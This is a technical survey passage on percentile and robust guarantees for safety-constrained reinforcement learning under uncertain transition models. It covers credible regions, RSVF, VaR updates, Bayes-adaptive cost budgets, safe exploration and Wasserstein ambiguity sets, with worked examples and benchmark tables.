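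In the corridor with 2 collisions in 100 crossings, only one state-action pair is uncertain, and it has two possible outcomes. The Hoeffding ball includes collision probabilities up to 0.17, while the credible ball ends at 0.061. This is also the exact 95th percentile, because the credible ball extends below zero on the other side, so the 5% of the posterior that it leaves out all lies above it. The credible region is therefore no larger here than the constraint needs. In Petrik and Russell's simulations, credible regions also gave tighter guarantees than Hoeffding balls. The gain was slight in the small RiverSwim benchmark, where the prior was uniform, and much larger in an inventory problem where the prior encoded how demand works.

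### Protection against harmless errors

Credible regions become larger than the constraint needs once there are three or more possible next states. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single transition into one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, and $\delta = 0.2$. The credible region, computed from 100 posterior draws, is a ball of radius 0.277. The worst model in it gives the bad state a probability of 0.18, so the guaranteed return is $0.25 - 1.25 \times 0.18 = 0.025$. The paper reports 0.17 for the percentile itself.

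Under this posterior, the bad state's probability exceeds $x$ with probability $(1-x)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives $x = 0.077$, so the exact percentile of the return is 0.153. This is somewhat below the reported figure but still six times the guarantee from the credible region.

The ball is wide mainly because the posterior is spread over how the probability divides between the two good states, which doesn't affect the return. In the worst case, that width becomes extra probability for the bad state. Under the posterior, there is only about a 2% chance that the bad state has a probability of 0.18 or more, so a user who wanted 80% confidence gets about 98%, with a lower guaranteed return. A set containing only the model with probabilities 0.461, 0.461 and 0.077 would have been enough here. Planning with it gives a return of 0.153, even though a single point has zero posterior probability.

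The same reasoning works over many steps. Let $\hat v$ be the guaranteed values of a policy and $v^*$ its true values. Petrik and Russell show that $\hat v \le v^*$ in every state whenever, for each action the policy takes,

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} p^\top \hat v \;\le\; (p^*_{s,a})^\top \hat v.$$

If $\hat v$ exceeded the true value anywhere, the excess would be largest at some state. The worst-case update there is no more optimistic than the true one, so the excess would be at most $\gamma$ times the largest excess at the next states. Since $\gamma < 1$, the largest excess would be smaller than itself, which is impossible.

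The condition involves only one vector, $\hat v$, the value function of the policy that the planner returns. A credible region makes the inequality hold for every possible vector at once, including vectors chosen with knowledge of the true model, and so protects every policy. In a Bayesian analysis the data are fixed and $\hat v$ depends only on them, so it is enough for the inequality to hold for $\hat v$ with high posterior probability.

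### Reshaping the region

One remedy keeps the credible region but changes its shape. Behzadian and colleagues prove that the guaranteed return falls short of the best percentile by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the region's span, the largest difference in expected value between two probability vectors in the same ball. The bound does not depend on the region's volume, so they give each next state its own weight in the distance that defines the ball. This makes the ball narrow in directions that change the return and lets it stay wide in others.

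Their method first solves the mean model to get a rough value function. It then finds the radius of an unweighted ball, chooses weights that minimise an upper bound on the span, and recomputes the radius, since the reweighted ball may leave too much of the posterior outside. In five benchmark problems with $\delta = 0.05$, they measured how far the guarantee fell below the best return in the mean model. Weighted $L_1$ balls reduced this gap by a geometric mean factor of 2.8. The gap shrank from 77% of the mean-model return to 12% in the cart-pole problem, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, but only from 97% to 90% in inventory management. With frequentist balls the average factor was 1.6, and there the theory requires the user to choose the weights on different data from those that set the radius.

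### RSVF

Petrik and Russell drop the requirement that the set contain most of the posterior. Their algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), builds sets that are only large enough for the value functions that come up during planning.

For a state-action pair and a value function $v$, let $g(v)$ be the $\delta/(SA)$ percentile of $p^\top v$ under the posterior. A vector $p$ is pessimistic enough for $v$ if $p^\top v \le g(v)$. A set is safe for $v$ exactly when it contains at least one such vector, because its worst case is then at most $g(v)$.

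1. Start a list with one value function.
2. For each state-action pair, find the smallest $L_1$ ball that contains a pessimistic enough vector for every value function on the list. The centre of the ball is free to move, and a linear program finds both the centre and the radius.
3. Solve the worst-case problem with these balls, which gives a new policy and a new value function.
4. Check whether every ball contains a pessimistic enough vector for the new value function. If so, return the policy and its guarantee. Otherwise add the new value function to the list and go back to step 2.

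In the first round the balls have radius zero, since one pessimistic vector per state-action pair is enough for one value function. They grow only if the resulting policy has a value function they don't cover. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, so after a set number of rounds the user can fall back on credible regions for the pairs that still fail the check.

Petrik and Russell compared RSVF with credible regions and Hoeffding balls on a single transition to five states with values 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets. At 95% confidence, the guarantee should be too high in about 5% of cases. This held for RSVF, but the guarantees from credible regions and Hoeffding balls were never too high. On complete decision problems, RSVF's guarantee was never too high either. It was still more cautious than necessary because it requires a confidence of $1-\delta/(SA)$ at every state-action pair and assumes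 that the bad cases happen everywhere at once.

### Taking the percentile inside the update

Lobo and colleagues avoid constructing a set at all. They put the percentile directly into the planning update:

$$(\mathcal{T}v)(s) = \max_a \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[\, \tilde p_{s,a}^\top (r_{s,a} + \gamma v) \,\big].$$

Here $\tilde p_{s,a}$ is a draw from the posterior, $r_{s,a}$ lists the rewards for each possible next state, and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ (value at risk) is the highest number that the bracketed quantity reaches with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In practice, the planner draws a fixed set of models. For each action, it computes the one-step return under every model and takes the empirical percentile of those returns. It then keeps the action with the highest percentile.

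Repeating the update leads to a unique answer. Raising every value by a constant $k$ raises the result by $\gamma k$, and raising some of the values never lowers it. One update therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two value functions by at most $\gamma$. This property, called contraction, also holds for ordinary planning.

The update is a nested risk measure, as in a Bayesian risk MDP, so its value need not bound the return under a fixed model. Setting $\alpha = \delta/S$ makes it a bound here. A deterministic policy uses one action per state, so only $S$ inequalities could fail. Each fails with posterior probability at most $\delta/S$, so all hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guaranteed return is then a lower bound on the percentile criterion.

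With 50 states and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ is 0.001. Only one draw in a thousand falls below that percentile, so estimating it takes many thousands of posterior draws. As the number $N$ of observations grows, Lobo and colleagues show that the guarantee falls short of the best percentile by at most about

$$\frac{2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/S)\,\sigma_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt N},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt N$ is approximately the largest posterior standard deviation of a one-step return. The number of states enters only through $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/S)$, which grows very slowly.

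The bound can still be loose in a particular problem. On the route with ten legs, $\delta/S$ is far below the 5% probability of a bad leg, so the update gives a total of 10, as the nested CVaR did, although the true 95th percentile of the total is 2.

### Where the factor of $\sqrt S$ comes from

With enough data the posterior is approximately normal, and the comparison with credible regions becomes exact. Along any one direction, the $\alpha$ percentile lies $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ standard deviations from the mean, or 1.64 for $\alpha = 0.05$. A credible region has to catch deviations in all $S-1$ independent directions together. A typical draw is about one standard deviation away in each, so its total distance is about $\sqrt{S-1}$. Lobo and colleagues prove that any credible region must, in some direction, be wider than the percentile requires by a factor of at least

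$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)},$$

where the numerator contains the $1-\alpha$ percentile of a chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the factor is 1.5 with 3 possible next states, 1.9 with 5 and 5.0 with 50.

An ellipsoid that extends 1.64 standard deviations in every direction is enough for a 95% guarantee on any single value function, although with 5 next states it contains only 39% of the posterior probability.

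The theorem concerns excess width in "some direction", which may not affect the return. A weighted region can be narrow along the value function and have its excess width in directions that do not affect the return. The factor of $\sqrt S$ therefore fairly describes the loss from a region with a poorly chosen shape, but not from every credible region.

### The benchmark results

Lobo and colleagues compared their method with seven others. For each problem they simulated a dataset, used Dirichlet priors to form a posterior, and drew two collections of models from it. They trained each method on random 80% samples of the first collection, then computed the 5th percentile of the resulting policy's expected return over the second. The table shows selected results for $\delta = 0.05$, with 95% confidence intervals. Inventory has 30 states and 30 actions, and Population, a pest-control problem,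 has 50 states and 5 actions.

| Method | Riverswim | Inventory | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR update | 68.54 ± 5.08 | 457.95 ± 0.74 | −4,577 ± 147 |
| $L_1$ credible region | 67.27 ± 0.0 | 369.67 ± 0.0 | −6,013 ± 1,178 |
| Weighted $L_1$ credible region | 67.9 ± 3.82 | 454.1 ± 4.16 | −5,408 ± 225 |
| Soft-Robust | 61.79 ± 1.46 | 460.6 ± 0.0 | −6,933 ± 155 |
| Hoeffding ball | 51.52 ± 6.06 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −9,127 ± 141 |

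The VaR update improves on credible regions most clearly in Population. In Inventory it beats the plain credible region by 24%, but the weighted region comes within 1% of the VaR update. In Riverswim the differences between these three methods are smaller than the uncertainty. Soft-Robust maximises the average return over the posterior and offers no guarantee about bad models. It performs best in Inventory, where caution evidently helps little, but does worse than both $L_1$ regions in Population. When Lobo and colleagues relaxed $\delta$ to 0.3, Soft-Robust overtook the VaR update in Riverswim and Population.

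The benchmark draws its training and test models from the same posterior, so it measures how well each method solves the percentile problem defined by that posterior. It would rank the methods the same way even if the prior were badly wrong about the real environment. It also scores only the policies, so it cannot measure how far each method's guaranteed return falls below the return its policy achieves.

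### Two value functions for one policy

In a constrained problem, a policy has one value function for reward and another for cost. A credible region covers both because it covers every value function, whereas a set built for the reward alone may give no protection on cost.

In the three-state example, suppose that the second state, one of the two with a good reward, also involves a collision with a cost of 1. The single model with probabilities 0.461, 0.461 and 0.077 gave the right guarantee for the return, but it doesn't give one for the cost. Its expected cost is 0.461, which is below the posterior average of 0.476, and the true expected cost exceeds it with a posterior probability of about 55%. An 80% bound would be about 0.57, so the original credible ball's bound of 0.61 is valid but loose.

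For a fixed deterministic policy $\pi$, the remedy is to compute a separate percentile bound for the cost, this time from the upper tail:

$$u(s) = \mathrm{VaR}_{1-\alpha}\big[\, c(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\, \tilde p_{s,\pi(s)}^\top u \,\big].$$

The argument for returns also applies to costs, with the direction of the bound reversed. With $\alpha = \delta/S$, the average of $u$ over the starting states is an upper bound on $C_P(\pi)$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. If this average is at most $d$, the policy meets the chance constraint over models.

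If the user also wants a guarantee on the return, it must share the failure probability $\delta$ with the constraint guarantee. Petrik and Russell's result for several value functions bounds the failure probability for each one separately, so one way to make both bounds hold together with probability $1-\delta$ is to use $\delta/2$ for each. With 50 states and a normal posterior, this raises the margin in each state from 3.09 to 3.29 standard deviations, and ten simultaneous bounds need 3.72. An ellipsoidal credible region with the same 99.9% level in each state as the single bound extends 9.2 standard deviations in every direction.

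Optimising a policy is harder than checking whether a given policy meets the constraint. Planners often solve a CMDP by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward and using the difference as the reward. A percentile bound on this difference does not bound the cost, because a high return can offset a high cost in the same model. The planner therefore still has to compute $u$ for the resulting policy.

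The best policy in a CMDP may also have to randomise, for instance when the budget lies between the costs of two actions. If the planner takes a percentile for each action and averages the results, more than one inequality per state can fail, so $\delta/S$ is too large for the argument above. The planner can use $\delta/(SA)$ instead, or average over the actions first and take one percentile per state.

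## What does safety mean for an agent that updates its beliefs as it acts?

A planner that works from a fixed log chooses its policy once, but an agent that keeps recording transitions can update its posterior after every step and change its behaviour accordingly. Each action then yields a reward, a cost and information that can improve later actions. A safety constraint for such an agent has to apply while it is still learning.

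### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

A Bayes-adaptive MDP treats learning as part of the decision problem. Its state is a pair $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $b$ is the current posterior over transition models, usually called the belief. When the agent takes action $a$ and sees the next state $s'$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$. The transition probability is

$$\Pr\big((s',b') \,\big|\, (s,b),a\big) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim b}\big[P(s'|s,a)\big].$$

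With a Dirichlet belief, each observed transition adds 1 to a single count. The dynamics of this enlarged MDP are known exactly, so ordinary planning methods can in principle solve it.

The one-step probabilities are posterior means that change as the agent learns. For the robot stuck in rubble, the probability of staying stuck starts at 0.95 and rises towards 1 with every failed attempt. Because the enlarged MDP includes this change, it gives the correct average cost, which the mean model underestimated.

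The planner needs no separate exploration bonus. An action that reveals which model is true leads to beliefs that allow better plans, and the expected return already includes the value of those plans. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a Bayes-adaptive policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the action's expected cost.

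### A budget averaged over models

With a cost constraint, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim b_0}\big[J_P(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{P\sim b_0}\big[C_P(\pi)\big] \le d,$$

where $b_0$ is the initial belief and $\pi$ may depend on the current belief. $C_P(\pi)$ is the expected cost of the whole run, including exploration, if $P$ is the true model. The constraint limits the average of these costs over $b_0$ and sets no limit for any single model.

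Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries. The long route earns a reward of 1 per delivery at no cost. A shortcut earns 2, but its floor is slippery with prior probability 0.1, in which case each crossing has an expected cost of 0.4. One crossing reveals whether the floor is slippery. The cost budget for all ten deliveries is 0.05, without discounting.

Always taking the shortcut has an average cost of 0.4, which is far over budget. But the robot can try the shortcut once and keep using it only if the floor is dry. This policy has an average reward of 19.1, compared with 10 for the long route. Its average cost is 0.04, which is within the budget, but its cost is 0.4 if the floor is slippery. These costs match those of the made-up posterior in the earlier table.

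The optimal policy exceeds the budget by even more. Trying the shortcut once leaves 0.01 of the average budget unused, and the robot can gain reward from that remainder only by crossing a slippery floor again. After learning that the shortcut is dangerous, the robot therefore takes it a second time with probability 0.25, which raises the expected cost in the slippery model to 0.5. If the budget had to hold in both models, the robot could try the shortcut the first time with probability at most 1/8, and its average reward would fall to 11.1.

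### Approximate planning with an averaged budget

Kim, Kim and Poupart (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm for this problem called CBEETLE. It keeps track of the admissible cost, the expected cost that the agent may still incur. This starts at $d$ and changes at each step according to

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

In planning, a linear programme divides the remaining budget among the possible next states to maximise expected reward. Only the total is constrained, so one outcome can receive nothing and another a large allowance, as in the slippery corridor. Kim and colleagues chose the expected-cost constraint mainly because it is easier to compute, and left percentile constraints and limits on single runs for later work.

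Exact planning fails because the number of histories grows exponentially. With 5 states and 2 actions, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by up to 10, so ten steps can produce ten billion. Some histories lead to the same Dirichlet counts, but the number of distinct beliefs still grows quickly. CBEETLE plans only for a sample of beliefs and approximates the value functions with a fixed set of polynomials. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation can cause the policy to violate the constraint.

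Lee, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, write the whole problem as one linear programme. Its variables $y(s,b,a)$ are the expected discounted numbers of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with belief $b$:

$$\max_{y\ge 0} \sum_{s,b,a} r(s,a)\,y(s,b,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,b,a} c(s,a)\,y(s,b,a) \le d,$$

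together with one equation for each pair $(s',b')$, which makes the visits to that pair match the discounted flow into it:

$$\sum_{a} y(s',b',a) = \mathbf{1}\big[(s',b')=(s_0,b_0)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s,b,a} \Pr\big((s',b')\,\big|\,(s,b),a\big)\, y(s,b,a).$$

Since there are infinitely many beliefs, the exact programme has infinitely many variables. Lee and colleagues keep a finite sample of beliefs. When an update leads to a belief outside the sample, the controller moves at random to a sampled belief within distance $\epsilon$, with similar beliefs more likely. They prove that this changes the optimal reward by at most

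$$\frac{\gamma\,\big(\tau(1-\gamma) + C_{\max}\big)\,R_{\max}}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}\;\epsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest one-step reward and cost, and $\tau$ is how far the budget could fall before no policy met it. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\tau = 70$ and one-step rewards and costs of at most 1, the bound is about $24{,}000\,\epsilon$. The largest possible total reward is 100, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.004. It also concerns only the optimal reward, and so does not limit the cost that the controller incurs when it runs.

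Lee and colleagues compared the two algorithms on several problems in which the agent sometimes slips and does not know how often. The table shows some of their results.

| Problem | Unknown slip probabilities | Budget | CBEETLE: cost, minutes | Linear programme: cost, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 25 | 25.0, 34.8 | 23.7, 0.1 |
| Cliff | 1 | 50 | 44.4, 180 | 44.7, 1.5 |
| Cliff | 1 | 30 | 54.6, 207 | 26.0, 1.5 |
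| Cliff | 4 | 50 | 63.0, 595 | 42.3, 7.9 |
| Cliff | 4 | 30 | 43.1, 657 | 22.4, 7.9 |

The chain is a weak test of safety because one action always costs 1 and the other costs nothing, so the agent can control its cost directly. In the cliff problem, the cost depends on how close the agent ends up to the edge, which depends on the unknown slips. CBEETLE exceeds the budget there in three of the four cases. Each problem used one fixed true slip probability, so the results show the cost in a single model, not the average cost that the algorithms constrain.

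The linear programme can also be far too cautious. In a cart-pole problem with a budget of 30, it predicted a cost of exactly 30, but the measured cost was 7.0. The reward bound does not rule out an equally large underestimate of the cost.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return. Suppose an operator recalls a robot at a random time $T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is safe if some return policy $\pi_r$ brings the robot back to its home state $s_0$ with high enough probability:

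$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim b}\,\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi_o}\big[\Pr_{P,\pi_r}(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } s_T)\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Moldovan and Abbeel write $\delta$ for the required probability of return itself. This requirement is again a budget averaged over the belief, with a cost of 1 for being stranded. Setting $\delta$ to 98% allows a 2% risk of stranding in every model, but it also allows stranding to be certain in models with a combined probability of 2% under the belief.

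The same return policy has to serve for all models. If the way home is through one state in half of the models and through another in the rest, a route home always exists, but the robot doesn't know which one to take. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They replace the belief by its mean model $\bar P$ and subtract a penalty at every step. For a total reward that lies between 0 and 1 in every model, the corrected value is never above the true average. The correction to the one-step reward is

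$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{P\sim b}\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s'|s,a) - \bar P(s'|s,a)\big)\big].$$

The exact correction multiplies each deviation $P - \bar P$ by the value of the next state under $P$. That value lies between 0 and 1, so the product is at least $\min(0, P - \bar P)$.

If the robot in the rubble always gets home once it is free, its true probability of return is 0.5, because it eventually escapes under one model and never under the other. The uncorrected mean model gives 1. The correction subtracts 0.05 per step, and the robot spends an average of 20 steps in the rubble in the mean model, so the corrected value is $1 - 20 \times 0.05 = 0$. This is a valid lower bound, but it overstates the probability of failure by a factor of two. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor in a grid world.

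The planner first finds the best return policy in the corrected mean model and then solves an ordinary CMDP for exploration. In a simulation based on terrain data from Mars, the rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area for 15,000 steps. Ordinary exploration soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy of the terrain map, a measure of uncertainty, by 3,214. Safe exploration reduced it by 7,680 at a safety level of 98% and by 35,975 at 70%. A 98% constraint that used the mean model without the correction did as badly as no constraint. Planning a step took about 6 seconds at the 98% level and 1.6 seconds for ordinary exploration.

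The algorithm re-plans after every step and treats the current state as the new home, so the 98% applies to each plan, not to the whole mission. If each of 50 successive moves independently carried the full 2% risk, the rover would have only a 36% chance of never being stranded.

### Posterior sampling with a tightened budget

In posterior sampling, the agent draws one model from its posterior at the start of each episode and plans as if that model were true, so it doesn't have to plan over beliefs. The sampled models vary more when the agent knows little, which leads it to try more varied behaviour.

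Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, add a constraint as follows. In episode $k$, the agent

1. draws a model $\hat P_k$ from the posterior;
2. finds the policy $\pi_k$ with the highest $J_{\hat P_k}(\pi) - (\lambda_k/\eta_k)\, C_{\hat P_k}(\pi)$, where $\lambda_k$ is the current price of cost and $\eta_k$ is a scaling factor that grows with $\sqrt k$;
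3. changes the price to $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + C_{\hat P_k}(\pi_k) + \epsilon_k - d\big)$;
4. runs $\pi_k$ for one episode and updates the posterior.

The price rises whenever the predicted cost exceeds the tightened budget $d-\epsilon_k$. The margin $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$.

The reward guarantee concerns Bayesian regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the budget, averaged over the prior. Over $K$ episodes it grows at most as $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. For the cost, Kalagarla and colleagues show that

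$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(C_P(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big]$$

stays below a constant that does not depend on $K$. This expectation also averages over the prior, and within the sum an episode below the budget offsets one above it. An agent that spent $2d$ in half of its episodes and nothing in the others would have a total violation of zero.

The proof assumes that the prior's support contains the true model. It also assumes that every model in the support has a policy with cost at most $c_0 < d$, and that the user knows $c_0$. The agent doesn't need to know such a policy in advance. The constant can be very large, because it covers an initial phase of

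$$\frac{80\,H^3S^2A}{(d-c_0)^2}$$

episodes in which the tightened budget may be impossible to meet, where $H$ is the episode length. Kalagarla and colleagues tested the method on a media-streaming problem with $H=10$, 11 buffer levels, 2 actions, $d=5$ and $c_0=1$. For these values the initial phase lasts 1.2 million episodes, but the experiment had only 400,000, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the violation in this test.

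The method did much better in practice. Kalagarla and colleagues cut the margins to a twentieth of their theoretical size, and almost all episodes still met the constraint. A few early policies broke it because the penalty weight on cost starts at zero. The cost counted uses of the faster service, so a policy that always chose the slower one would have been safe in every model.

*Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) studies a single run of $T$ steps with a limit on the long-run average cost. Its bound on total violation grows as $\sqrt T$, so the average violation per step goes to zero. When no policy meets the limit in the sampled model, the agent takes the fastest route to the least-visited state, and it plans without the limit until a later sample is feasible.

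### Risk aversion over models and runs

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) replace the average return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP with its CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\delta$ of runs. These runs may be bad because of a bad model, unlucky transitions, or both. They prove that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary who can raise the probability of any combination of model and path by a factor of at most $1/\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$ the factor is 20, so the adversary could make a bad model 4 times as likely and an unlucky path within it 5 times as likely.

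Their method maximises CVaR and has no cost constraint, but the same measure could limit cost by requiring $\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(\text{cost of a run}) \le d$. This would be stricter than a CVaR constraint over models, because averaging the runs within each model can only lower the CVaR. In the delivery example, suppose 40% of slippery crossings cause a collision, which has a cost of 1. Trying the shortcut once then has an overall collision probability of 0.04 and a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ of $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$, so the constraint would forbid it.

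Rigter and colleagues search a tree of possible futures in which the agent and the adversary take turns. In a game with six bets and an unknown probability of winning, the search came within 0.02 of the best CVaR for the worst 3% of runs. It took 18 seconds per episode, whereas value iteration on the enlarged state space took 8,620 seconds. In a navigation problem, value iteration was not feasible. The average return of the worst 3% of runs there was 23.5 with the tree search and 5.6 with a planner that maximised the mean, but the mean return over all runs was lower with the tree search, at 29.6 compared with 50.2. The test models came from the prior, so these results assume that the prior is correct.

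Recent risk-averse methods mostly avoid planning over future beliefs. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses a posterior quantile in each planning update, so the policy changes as the belief does. Han and colleagues re-optimise their two-level risk measure after each batch of data and expect near-optimal behaviour only in the long run. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a policy-gradient method to handle both model uncertainty and randomness within runs, and its online version is consistent as episodes accumulate. A plan that treats the current posterior as fixed assigns no value to gathering information, so exploration has to come from elsewhere. Wang and Zhou explore by sampling from the posterior.

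### Budgets that hold in every episode

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires $C_{P^*}(\pi_n) \le d$ in every episode $n$, with high probability over the whole of learning. Low expected cost in other episodes, or under models other than the true model $P^*$, therefore cannot offset a violation. The constraint still limits only the expected cost within each episode.

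Their algorithm draws functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, as candidates for the true dynamics. The policy must meet a tightened budget in all of them. If one candidate is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, meeting the tightened budget in that candidate ensures that the policy also meets the original budget in the real environment. This happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of candidates is at least

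$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\big(1 - \exp\big(-n_x(\tfrac12 B^2 + \phi(\zeta))\big)\big)}.$$

Here $n_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ bounds the error of the prior model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required accuracy increases. With $\delta=0.05$, $B=1$ and $\phi(\zeta)=2$, the bound is about 66,000 candidates for 4 state variables and 1.5 billion for 8. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover these smaller samples. The guarantee also requires a known value of $B$ and an initial policy that stays within the budget by a margin in every model the prior knowledge allows.

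*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) checks the budget $d$ at every step, using a fallback policy already known to be safe. Before each action, the agent computes an upper bound on the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback, and adds the cost so far. If the total is not below $d$, the agent switches to the fallback for the rest of the episode. The expected cost stays within the budget if the set of models used to compute the bound contains the true model, which happens with probability $1-\delta$.

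If the set includes the slippery floor, the delivery robot never tries the shortcut under this rule, because a single crossing could have an expected cost of 0.4. It also learns nothing about the floor by staying on the long route. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore consider it critical that an agent can learn about states before visiting them. Their simulated rover does this by measuring terrain height from a distance.

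## How do Wasserstein and moment-based ambiguity sets protect a constraint?

A distributionally robust method requires the expected cost to stay within the budget under the worst member of an ambiguity set. An ambiguity set can be a set of next-state distributions $P(\cdot|s,a)$ for each state and action, such as those close to an estimate. It can also be a set of probability distributions over whole transition models, which suits a user who has some idea of how plausible the models are but can't specify a single distribution. The two are easy to confuse because, under certain conditions, a problem with distributions over models reduces to one with next-state distributions.

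### Distributions over whole models

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) starts from nested sets of models, each with its own confidence level. Suppose an engineer is certain that a crossing's collision probability is at most 0.2, and at least 90% confident that it is at most 0.04. The worst distribution that fits this description puts 90% of its probability on 0.04 and 10% on 0.2, so the average collision probability is $0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.056$. A robust method given only the outer set would have to plan for 0.2.

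Xu and Mannor prove that the best policy against the worst admissible distribution is also the best policy in an ordinary robust MDP with a single set of models, so it can be computed in polynomial time under mild conditions. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) extends the approach to confidence sets that are disjoint as well as nested.

According to Grand-Clément, the reduction works when the uncertainty is independent across states, the set of mean models is convex and compact, and the environment draws a new model at every step without the agent seeing it. The expected return then depends only on the mean model at each step, so an adversary who picks a distribution over models is in effect picking its mean. The same holds for expected cost.

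Redrawing the model at every step may describe gusts of wind, but not a floor whose friction is fixed and unknown. For the robot stuck in rubble, redrawing gives the mean model's cost of 16.8, whereas a single draw gives the true average of 54.6. The two versions agree when no run visits a state twice, because each uncertain probability then enters a run at most once. Grand-Clément notes that when the model is drawn once and states recur, finding the best policy is intractable in general, even with two possible models.

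### The Wasserstein ball and its dual

For next-state distributions, a common ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball. Let $\mathrm{dist}(x,y)$ be a distance between states, and let $\kappa(x,y)$ be the amount of probability that a transport plan moves from $x$ to $y$. The Wasserstein distance between the estimate $\hat P$ and another distribution $P$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

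$$W(\hat P, P) = \min_{\kappa \ge 0} \sum_{x,y} \kappa(x,y)\,\mathrm{dist}(x,y), \qquad \sum_y \kappa(x,y) = \hat P(x), \quad \sum_x \kappa(x,y) = P(y).$$

Moving 0.05 of the probability a distance of 2 contributes 0.1 to the Wasserstein distance $W$. The Wasserstein ball contains every $P$ with $W(\hat P,P) \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the ambiguity radius.

This ball contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one takes only a search over a single number. Let $u(y)$ be the expected future cost from state $y$. Then

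$$\max_{W(\hat P,P)\le\epsilon} \sum_y P(y)\,u(y) \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\epsilon + \sum_x \hat P(x)\, \max_y \big[ u(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(x,y) \big] \Big\}.$$

*Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (Neufeld and Sester, 2022) uses the version for returns, with the minimum and maximum exchanged. The adversary may move the probability at $x$ to any state $y$, but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times the distance. The term $\lambda\epsilon$ offsets the penalty for the distance $\epsilon$ that the ambiguity set allows.

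Suppose a robot's next state is "clear", "near" (close to a person) or "collision", with expected future costs of 0, 0.1 and 1. In 100 logged transitions, it reached "clear" 90 times, "near" 10 times and "collision" never, so the estimated expected cost is 0.01. Let the three states lie on a line, one unit apart, and let $\epsilon = 0.05$.

Moving probability from "near" to "collision" raises the cost by 0.9 per unit of distance, compared with 0.5 from "clear" to "collision" and 0.1 from "clear" to "near". The adversary therefore uses its whole allowance to move 0.05 from "near" to "collision", and the worst-case cost is $0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.055$. In the dual, the optimal multiplier is $\lambda = 0.9$, at which no move raises the cost by more than $\lambda$ times the distance moved. The sum over states is then the estimated cost of 0.01, and the allowance adds $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$,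 for the same total of 0.055.

Any other $\lambda$ gives a higher figure, such as 0.06 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.075 for $\lambda = 0.5$. This is convenient for a safety constraint, because a solver that stops before finding the best $\lambda$ overstates the worst-case cost.

Inserting the dual into the planning update gives the robust Bellman update for the cost of a deterministic policy $\pi$:

$$u(s) = c(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \min_{\lambda\ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\epsilon + \sum_x \hat P(x|s,\pi(s))\, \max_y \big[u(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(x,y)\big] \Big\}.$$

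The update is a contraction, so repeating it converges to a unique answer. If the adversary may choose the worst distribution separately for each state and action (rectangularity), the average of $u$ over the starting states is the highest expected cost of $\pi$ under any model in the set. The policy meets its worst-case constraint exactly when this average is at most $d$.

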